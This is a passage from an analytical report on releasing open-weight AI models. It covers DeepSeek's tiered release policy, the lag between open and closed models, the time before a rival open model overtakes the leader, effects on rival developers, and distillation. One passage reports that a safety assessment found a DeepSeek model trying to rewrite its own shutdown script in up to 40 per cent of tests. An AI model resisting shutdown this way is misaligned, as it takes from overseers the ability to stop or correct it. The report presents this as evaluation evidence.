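Unlike Z.ai's delay, a staged release can stop. If defenders report at the second stage that they need six more months, a developer following the scheme would wait. It would then probably lose the lead that made displacement possible, so it has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful evidence as favoring release.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that combined several of these ideas. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company would judge each model separately in four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which a system escapes human direction. A model's overall ranking would not decide its tier.

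In each field, DeepSeek would compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. A model below the best open one is L1, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after ordinary assessment. A model that matches or beats the best open one but is below the closed frontier is L2. A model that reaches the closed frontier is L3.

For L2, DeepSeek would first carry out what it calls a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to unacceptable danger. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three further conditions: DeepSeek must apply its safety measures, prioritizing those that still work after release; test the model without protective filters and consider releasing it in stages; and get its ethics committee's approval. For L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line,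 and the company records that margin internally.

The status of this policy is unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and printed screenshots of the company's transparency page from before and after. It described the document's contents using copies that social media users had saved. It gave no reason for the removal, but said many developers had read the document as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published after the removal, does not mention it and presents the policy as current. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error or reconsidering the policy. Until it explains the removal or applies the tiers to a release, the tiers are better evidence of how a leading open developer thinks about the problem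 than of what it will do.

This rule comes closest, of those considered here, to addressing displacement directly. A model that led open models in general ability but trailed them in all four dangerous fields would be L1, and DeepSeek could release it without special approval. A model that also led in a dangerous field could still be released as L2, with more work. Even L3 is not a complete ban. In most circumstances, the policy would therefore have allowed the release of a model strong enough to displace the leader, and it would have made release easiest when the developer had limited the model's dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues had earlier proposed replacing the general choice between open and closed with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

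Applying the tiers to results from other companies' models shows how much depends on the choice of test.

| Model and test | Result | Tier on that test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, retrained, diagnosing failed experiments | Ahead of open rivals, behind o3 | L2 |
| gpt-oss, retrained, tacit knowledge | One point ahead of o3 | L3 |
| GLM-5.3, ExploitBench (Z.ai's run) | Behind only two closed models | L2 |
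| GLM-5.3, CyberGym | Ahead of the same two closed models | L3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, Moonshot's hacking test | 81%, against 85.7% for a DeepSeek model | L1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal of hacking skills, same test | 90.5% | L2 or L3 |

GLM-5.3 could fall into either of the upper tiers for cyberattack, L2 or L3. Building an attack is closer to actual harm than finding a known flaw, so an assessor might reasonably give ExploitBench more weight and choose L2. A cautious assessor would use the worst result and choose L3. The one-point lead over o3 that would put gpt-oss in L3 could easily be chance. DeepSeek would leave such questions to expert judgement, since its policy sets no numerical limits.

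The experts would mostly be DeepSeek's own staff. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the ethics committee would have at least seven members from departments including management, safety, law and product development, and could invite outsiders when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek would keep its testing teams independent of its release teams, but did not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. An outsider trying to check an L3 release would then face much the same problem as METR did with OpenAI's thresholds.

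DeepSeek's test without filters may also be milder than OpenAI's retraining. In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI published an assessment of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. The difference shows why a developer should test an open model without filters. But a model without filters can still have its trained refusals, and an attacker will remove those too. If DeepSeek left the refusals in place during its test, it could put a model in L1 that would reach L2 after retraining that costs a few thousand dollars.

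The tiers also shift as other companies release models. When a closed laboratory releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model can move from L3 to L2 without any change in its capabilities. This is partly reasonable, because defenders may by then have had access to the stronger model. But DeepSeek could sometimes get an easier tier by waiting. The red lines are meant to stay fixed, and 程 reports that DeepSeek would record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which might reveal a series of small increases. Without a stated limit on the total, the committee would have to decide when the increases had become too large.

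The boundary between L1 and L2 moves in a similar way, and it depends partly on other developers' restraint. Moonshot has already removed hacking material from a model before release, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. If all the leading open developers did this, they could keep competing for ordinary users while the hacking ability of the best freely available model stayed roughly the same. But if one of them published a model much better at hacking, the others could then release models just below that level as L1, without special approval.

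## How quickly rival open models appear

A developer that publishes the best open model will soon lose that position, so one reply to the objection is that a single release changes little. The strength of this reply depends on the succession interval, the time between one leading open-weight model and the next that beats it. Commentators more often quote the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open model matching it.

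The lag between closed and open models can differ widely from the time between one leading open model and the next. Suppose the lag is a year, but a new open leader appears every month. A developer that releases an open model as good as next month's leader gives attackers about a month's head start, however long the lag. If it released one as good as the best closed model, the head start would be close to a year.

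### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure an open model's lag is to count the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. Raschka did this for the largest open releases since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon Ergo 175.

Those figures are for release day, when the lag is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle". A lag measured just after a release will therefore be shorter than one measured just before the next.

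Raschka's method also treats benchmark scores as exact, while the research group Epoch AI tried to allow for error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

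"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. A model that is probably still worse can pass that test, and noisier data makes passing easier. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch has found that the closed frontier rises by about 14 points a year, which gives a similar rough estimate of seven months.

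The choice of benchmarks matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, with scores usually set 5 percentage points apart. The gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests.

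CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The contrast arises partly because both models are near the top of the GPQA scale, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

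Private benchmarks can make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI also funded one private benchmark, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. But according to the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap on real work is probably larger than on any test, because the big closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from.

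Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. The same analysis found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has widened since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models are catching up twice as fast in each new era of AI development. Open models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, whose release Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current era of AI agents.

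These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the closed model that began each era, and by then the closed laboratories have better models. Open models could match that first model sooner in each new era and still be further behind the newest closed model.

### The lag in hacking

The lag in dangerous fields matters more to the objection than the general lag. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had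 found lags of six to ten months.

AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks for them, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may be bad at sustaining a long task. AISI also did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, at hacking. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the closed frontier in hacking than in overall ability, while a developer releasing a safe model would aim for the opposite.

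UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, so that estimate has a wide margin of error. They did not estimate K3's lag in months.

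The most recent figure, from October, comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They report that GLM-5.3 led open models with 160 points on a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

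Epoch's estimate that open models lag by six to seven months looks longer than AISI's four to seven, but much of the difference comes from the starting date. Epoch counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, while AISI counted from release. GLM-5.3 was about five months behind on the day it was released. Fasano and colleagues similarly report a gap of about five months between Claude Mythos Preview and an open model with similar skill at building attacks.

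None of these studies measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results on hacking.

### The open leaders of 2026

No index covers the whole year, so the list below combines several. It uses the day on which the weights became public.

| Model | Developer | Weights public in 2026 | Where it led open models | Days until the next overall leader |
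|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January | Overall | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April | Overall, narrowly | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April | Overall | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | Unconfirmed | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | Overall and cyber | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 27 July | Overall and cyber | 100 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Late August | Cyber | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November | Overall | Still leading on 3 December |

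The five completed intervals average 56 days and range from 13 to 100. Closed models follow one another about as quickly. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic between them have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era.

Some of the leads are doubtful. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored 148.2, 149.9 and 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, but the margins of error are several points wide, so GLM-5.1 may not have been better than Kimi K2.5. Without GLM-5.1, the next leader after Kimi K2.5 would be Kimi K2.6, 83 days later. Epoch had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI tested it as a candidate for the best open model at hacking, but on short tasks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5. If it did lead overall, it replaced Kimi K2.6 after four days and led for 53.

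GLM-5.2's lead is better supported. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model both overall and in hacking, and WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reports that it also came first among open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, which matches Raschka's figure of 95 days after the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

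It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 took the overall lead. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and held the weights for two weeks before publishing them. KrASIA describes its gains as concentrated in software engineering, long agent tasks and some security work. If it led overall, Kimi K3's hundred days would split into intervals of roughly 32 and 68 days.

Counting only the releases that seemed important changes the intervals. Lambert's October timeline of key open models includes just four from 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5 came out on 11 February and GLM-5.2 followed 125 days later, but the next two intervals were only 41 and about 32 days.

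GLM-5.2 led in hacking for 41 days and Kimi K3 for about a month. GLM-5.3 was still first on Epoch's index in mid-October, seven weeks after its release. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test. It may also have overtaken GLM-5.3, but Moonshot and Epoch score on different scales.

### How much earlier a safe model would have arrived

If a developer had published a safe model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 28 July, the day after Kimi K3's weights came out, anyone could have downloaded a model with that level of general ability 99 days earlier than they actually could. The same calculation for the four earlier changes of leader gives 69, 12, 56 and 40 days. The average of all five is 55 days, or about eight weeks.

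This is nearly the worst case for a model one step ahead, because it assumes that the developer publishes at the very start of each interval. If the developer had instead published the next leader's equal on a random day between 27 January and 4 November, the expected figure would be the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice their total:

(70² + 13² + 57² + 41² + 100²) ÷ (2 × 281) ≈ 36 days.

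That is more than half of 56 because a random day is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one.

The figure for a dangerous field can be very different from the figure for general ability. A safe model released in July that equaled K3.1 Pro in every respect would also have been well ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking. But GLM-5.3 appeared about a month later. If GLM-5.3 was at least as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro, the safe model would have brought that level of hacking ability forward by only about a month, compared with 99 days for general ability.

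These calculations assume that rivals would have published on the same dates whatever the safe developer did, but a strong release could change their plans.

How far a safe open model that matches the closed frontier would advance the open frontier depends on its release date. No public closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index before 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was better on that index than anything available in July. A safe model published on 28 July at the level of the best closed one would therefore have arrived at most 99 days early. In this case, matching the closed frontier would have brought capabilities forward by no more time than matching the next open leader.

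A safe open model released on 17 June, the day after GLM-5.2, would have made a large difference. If it had equalled the next open leader, Kimi K3, it would have reached that level 40 days early. The closed frontier was already beyond K3's level, because Claude Fable 5 had come out on 9 June and K3 only matched GPT-5.5, which came out in April. The first open model known to have passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index is K3.1 Pro, so a safe model at the closed frontier could have been as much as 140 days early.

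It is uncertain when open models will match today's closed frontier. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 31 points. If open models catch up with Fable 5.2 as quickly as K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.1, they will match it in January 2027. If they take as long as Amazon Ergo took to match Fable 5, they will match it in May. The lag on private benchmarks would put the date between July and September. Publishing a safe open model as good as Fable 5.2 now would therefore make that capability openly available between about six weeks and nine months earlier.

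In hacking, such a release would have been a much larger step than beating the open leader. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and an open model of equal skill published the next day would have been about five months ahead of GLM-5.3. Its lead would have been longer on Epoch's index, where Mythos Preview scores 165 and no open model had matched it by mid-October.

The reply that rivals appear quickly is thus fairly strong for a model one step ahead of the open leader and much weaker for one at the closed frontier. It also applies only to a single release. A model that leads for eight weeks has little time to win users, so a developer that wants to stay in front has to keep publishing. If it always releases a model equal to the next open leader about eight weeks before that leader appears, attackers get every new capability that much earlier and always have a better model than they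 otherwise would.

### What could lengthen the intervals

Every confirmed overall leader in the table came from Moonshot or Z.ai. If Z.ai had released no open models in 2026 and no other company had taken its place, the lead would have passed from one of Moonshot's Kimi models to the next at intervals of 83, 98 and 100 days, raising the average from 56 days to 94. DeepSeek or Alibaba might have filled some of those gaps, but the lead changed so quickly in 2026 in large part because two companies were willing to publish their models.

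Developers' willingness to release open models could change. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, although both companies had earlier built large followings for their open models. DeepSeek has drafted a rule under which it might withhold the weights of its most capable models. But Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights.

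Developers could also wait longer before publishing their weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and the delays for K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were about as long. If developers extended these delays to 90 days, the open frontier would fall further behind the closed one. The intervals between successive leading open models would lengthen only during the transition, because once every developer waits 90 days, the releases are as far apart as before.

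If more developers remove hacking skills before release, as Moonshot did, the intervals between rival open models could lengthen for hacking alone. A safe developer that left its model's hacking skills intact would then make them openly available much further ahead of rivals than you would expect from the general rankings.

Technical and financial obstacles could slow all developers of open models. Interconnects predicts that closed laboratories may pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback, because companies that give their weights away receive much less of it. It also says the long-term position of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next model.

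Further training of existing base models could shorten the intervals instead. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. GLM-5.3's weights came out only about ten weeks after GLM-5.2's, even though it is much better at building attacks. A rival that already has a strong base model may be able to catch up in a dangerous skill without another long and expensive pretraining run.

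### Why past intervals say little about a sudden jump

Five intervals from one year are a small sample, and the longest is nearly eight times the shortest. They also come from a period when each new open leader was usually moderately better than the last. To estimate the lead of a model several steps ahead, a developer has to add the intervals together. If a developer had released a model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 21 April, the day after Kimi K2.6 came out, it would have appeared 197 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

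Even that sum assumes that rivals already know roughly how to make the later models. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. The intervals within an era show how fast companies improve on methods they all understand, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it takes to discover a method that only one company has.

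If a safe developer made such a discovery and published the resulting model, how much sooner the open frontier advanced would depend on when someone else would have found the same method. Publishing the weights might also help rivals work out the method and soon produce equally capable models. An observer who saw those models arrive within weeks could wrongly conclude that they had been about to appear anyway.

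Studies of the lag also can't measure how long a gap lasts until an open model closes it. *How far behind are open models?* leaves out scores that only closed models have reached, since nobody knows how long those gaps will last. This is a sensible way to compare years, but it means that the capabilities that are hardest to copy enter the data last.

In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured between closed and open models did not show whether open models would repeat those advances. Within weeks of that warning, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests. This was fast, but it is only one case, and closed models had improved further by the time GLM-5.3's weights were public.

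Extrapolating the general trend has a mixed record too. Dborin's *Prediction* used the time open models had taken to match closed ones to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day the best open model was 93 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had come out a few weeks earlier, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it scored 174 on Epoch's general index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

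## Whether a strong open release speeds up or slows down its rivals

Estimates of how early a safe model would arrive treat rivals' release dates as fixed, but rivals may react to its release, which would change when every later model appears.

Suppose a new open leader appears every 56 days, and a safe developer releases a model as capable as the next leader 56 days before that leader is due. If rivals don't react, attackers get one level of capability 56 days sooner and every later level on the usual date. If the release helps rivals publish each later model 14 days sooner, the next four models add another 56 days of early access in total, as much as the release itself did. If it delays each later model by 14 days instead, the delays to those four models add up to 56 days and offset the original head start. A small change in rivals' pace can therefore matter more than the head start, especially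 if the later models are more dangerous.

### How rivals can build on a release

A rival can download the weights and train them further, which saves the cost of pretraining. Nvidia did this in 2025 with Llama Nemotron Ultra. It took Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, cut it down to 253 billion parameters and trained it partly on answers from DeepSeek R1. Nvidia released the resulting open model less than three months after R1 came out and reported that it beat R1 on several reasoning tests.

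Further training an open model mainly helps companies that lack a strong base model of their own. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so a safe open model slightly better than its own would have saved it little. A strong release probably does more to bring in new competitors than to speed up the leaders.

Nvidia's use of R1's answers is an example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open model is convenient to distil because a rival can run it privately, without an account that could be banned, and read all of its written reasoning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that closed providers often hide or summarise this reasoning, which would be the most valuable material to copy.

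Rivals can copy methods too. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used an architecture closely modelled on DeepSeek V3's. Lambert thinks that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from deliberately building on each other's published work. He adds that when Meta's Llama was the leading open model, researchers in both America and China ran their experiments on it, and the results influenced later models. Researchers now use Qwen in the same way.

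In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tried to measure such an effect on research. The study followed about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before and after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. It compared them with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity fell in the first week, probably because they were trying out the new model. It then rose, and Habibi estimates the overall increase at 40 to 140 per cent, depending on the method and period. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, but activity had already increased by a smaller amount before then.

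The study counts code contributions, which may not have led to better models. LLaMA also appeared when researchers had few strong open models. Today they can choose among Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, so one more model of similar strength would probably have a smaller effect.

Releasing the weights reveals a model's architecture, but a safe developer has some control over what else rivals learn. It could publish its safety methods in full and say little about how it made the model more capable. Rivals could still train the model further or distill it, since both require only the weights.

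### Pressure to answer a release

A release can also push rivals to publish sooner or to publish more. Taboga points out that after DeepSeek R1, American companies released open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. R1 cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and Nvidia had published open models before it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Training such a model takes longer than a few days, so Kimi K3 could have affected only the release date.

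Another kind of pressure could raise the open frontier directly. Habibi examined 86 models and found that developers were less likely to publish a model's weights the further the model was ahead of the best open one. A lead of 10 points on a 100-point test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of an open release. This makes commercial sense, since a company with a large lead can charge for access, while one with a small lead loses little by giving the weights away.

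A strong safe release reduces every rival's lead over the best open model. A company that had planned to sell a model 12 points ahead might then be only 2 points ahead and decide to publish it. The companies in Habibi's data may have differed in other ways that explain the pattern, and the models all date from before 2025, but the incentive still seems to exist. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a product director at Z.ai who said the company had to be open for now if it wanted people to use its models. A better free competitor would make it even harder for Z.ai to win users with a closed model.

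### Ball's argument that open models slow progress

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, argued the opposite in July 2026, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he thinks open models help the adoption of capable AI about as much as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models. If a free model soon matches each new leading model, companies cannot earn back the billions they spend on training, and investors have less reason to fund the next one.

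Ball's argument is mainly about the closed frontier, but it also applies to companies that publish their weights. Moonshot and Z.ai sell subscriptions and access to their models, and would lose some customers to a competitor's better free model.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free products need not discourage investment. Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud computing business on it. Stout adds that free substitutes pose little threat while customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers stop, they have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price.

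That last point is a reason to consider open models fair competition, but it doesn't refute Ball's prediction. If customers stop paying extra for the best models, companies will presumably spend less on training them. The Linux example is more relevant, though it shows only that money can move to other parts of an industry, such as applications and cloud services, not that those businesses would pay for ever larger training runs.

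So far, spending has not fallen. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Total weekly use there rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025, when R1 came out, to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 per cent, but their use still grew nearly fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, a rough guide to demand for AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

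These figures count against a strong version of Ball's claim, that open models stop investment from growing. They don't show whether investment would have grown faster without open models. Token counts also don't measure revenue, since a company can serve more tokens while earning less on each.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a leading model's share of revenue on the same marketplace halved within twelve weeks of the launch period. Newer models from other companies accounted for about four fifths of the share it lost over the first year, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. Some of those newer models were closed, so a company would lose its position quickly even if some of its competitors stopped publishing weights. Total revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold over the same year, so the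 typical leading model earned roughly as much in dollars as before.

A safe open release would therefore add one more competitor to a market where every model already has only months to recover its cost. Rivals can lose share and still pay for their next models if the market keeps growing this fast, but the same loss would hurt them much more if growth slows. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually easily, and Zhang and colleagues think large companies with established systems switch more slowly.

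### Which rivals could run short of money

Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt some open developers much more than others. Taboga found that over the three days around its launch, shares in Z.ai, listed as Zhipu AI, fell by 35 per cent and shares in MiniMax by 17 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1 per cent, and Xiaomi rose by 4 per cent. These last three have large businesses besides AI to support them.

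Other news also moved markets on those days, including company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga doesn't claim that Kimi K3 caused the falls. But the difference between the companies fits the idea that a strong open model most hurts firms that sell similar models and little else.

Moonshot and Z.ai, which set the pace of the open frontier in 2026, both depend on their models for income, so a safe free model that took many of their customers could slow them down. This could help the displacement plan more than winning users would, since a rival that cannot afford to develop its next model will never release it. Smaller developers may also give up on general models. Lambert expects the concentration of users on a few open models to push many of them into niches, though some of these developers may have good safety practices.

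Any such slowdown would take time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four weeks after its shares fell, presumably because the work was already well advanced. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight companies could face funding difficulties by the end of the year, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Rivals can start learning from a release on the day the weights come out. A release is therefore more likely to speed rivals up at first, and would slow them down later only if they lost enough revenue to reduce what they can afford to train.

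### Formal models of open release

Habibi also built an economic model in which a technology company looks at the best open model available and decides whether to pay to train a better one. If it does, it can sell access to the new model or publish it and let outsiders help improve it. As the existing open model gets better, a new one is generally worth less to the company. Eventually only large companies, which can use the new model in many of their own products, still build one.

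This supports Ball's view, but the result depends partly on Habibi's assumption that the cost of developing a new model rises in proportion to the quality of the best open one. A rival that starts from the open weights can avoid much of that cost, as Nvidia did. Habibi also chose the numbers to illustrate the general pattern, and the analysis includes only one company making the decision, so it leaves out the pressure to respond to a competitor.

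*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several laboratories to develop AI that could surpass human experts. A catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Finishing earlier gives it a better chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

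The table gives Gan's results for three laboratories in an illustrative scenario where a race at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race and keep findings private | 50% | 18 months |
| Same, but finishing early no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Every laboratory publishes all capability findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months |

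Full publication slows the race in two ways. No laboratory can get ahead, so none can win a prize by going faster. Each laboratory's research also brings everyone's finishing date forward a little, rather than bringing only its own forward a lot. With three laboratories, one that adds a given amount of danger gains only a third as much time as it would if research were kept private, so it has less reason to speed up.

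One strong open release is much less than full publication. Other laboratories can use what it reveals while keeping their own findings private, so they can still get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read what the companies publish. The model therefore suggests that universal openness could slow development, but not that one company's release would.

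The laboratories in Gan's model also slow down for a different reason from the companies in Ball's argument. They worry about catastrophe and expect safety research to reduce the risk. If safety research taught them nothing, they would not slow down at all. Ball expects companies to slow down because they cannot earn enough. Gan's model can't test that claim because the laboratories' goals don't include revenue from customers during the race.

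*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses its price and how much technical information to publish. More openness makes the developer's model easier for customers to adapt, but can also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor. The paper holds model quality fixed, so it cannot show whether openness makes models improve faster. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses how rules about openness change what a developer chooses to release.

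A model of the displacement plan would need rivals that can both copy a safe release and lose customers to it. Neither Gan nor Habibi includes both effects. Testing such a model would require data on how rivals changed their training budgets and schedules after a release, which companies rarely publish. But if public releases from Z.ai and MiniMax fell behind those from Alibaba and Tencent in the year after Kimi K3, that would be some evidence that a strong open model slows the rivals with the least money.

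### How much of the pace comes from distilling closed models

All of this assumes that open developers set their own pace. If they mostly copy closed models, their pace depends more on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release, and an extra open model may change little.

In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. He thinks it cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them within a few months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distillation earlier that year. According to Taboga, Anthropic alleged that more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts were involved, with some 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 3.4 million of those exchanges were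 attributed to Moonshot and concerned reasoning, coding and tool use.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that distillation campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

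The scale of these campaigns suggests that Chinese companies find distillation valuable, but it doesn't show how much slower they would progress without it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation part of the reason for the companies' rapid progress, according to Just Security.

Ball and Lambert doubt that distillation explains most of that progress. Uren reports that Ball did not think it could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's employer had complained about distillation, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play it down. Lambert has more reason to do so because he builds open models. Still, in February he thought distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept up, though he thought it was becoming less important because models now learn more from attempting tasks themselves than from a teacher's answers.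 By mid-2026 he expected that restricting distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

One reason to expect distillation to work less well on long tasks is that a model that copies a teacher learns what to do in situations the teacher reached, but its own mistakes soon take it into others. According to a formula Taboga gives, a model that departs from the teacher's path in 1 per cent of steps will do so at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 87 per cent of 200-step tasks. A model that has practised the tasks itself has also practised recovering from its errors.

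The dates also limit how much distillation could have helped Kimi K3. Stout reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model at industrial scale. But Claude Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable could have influenced only the last part of K3's training. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for longer.

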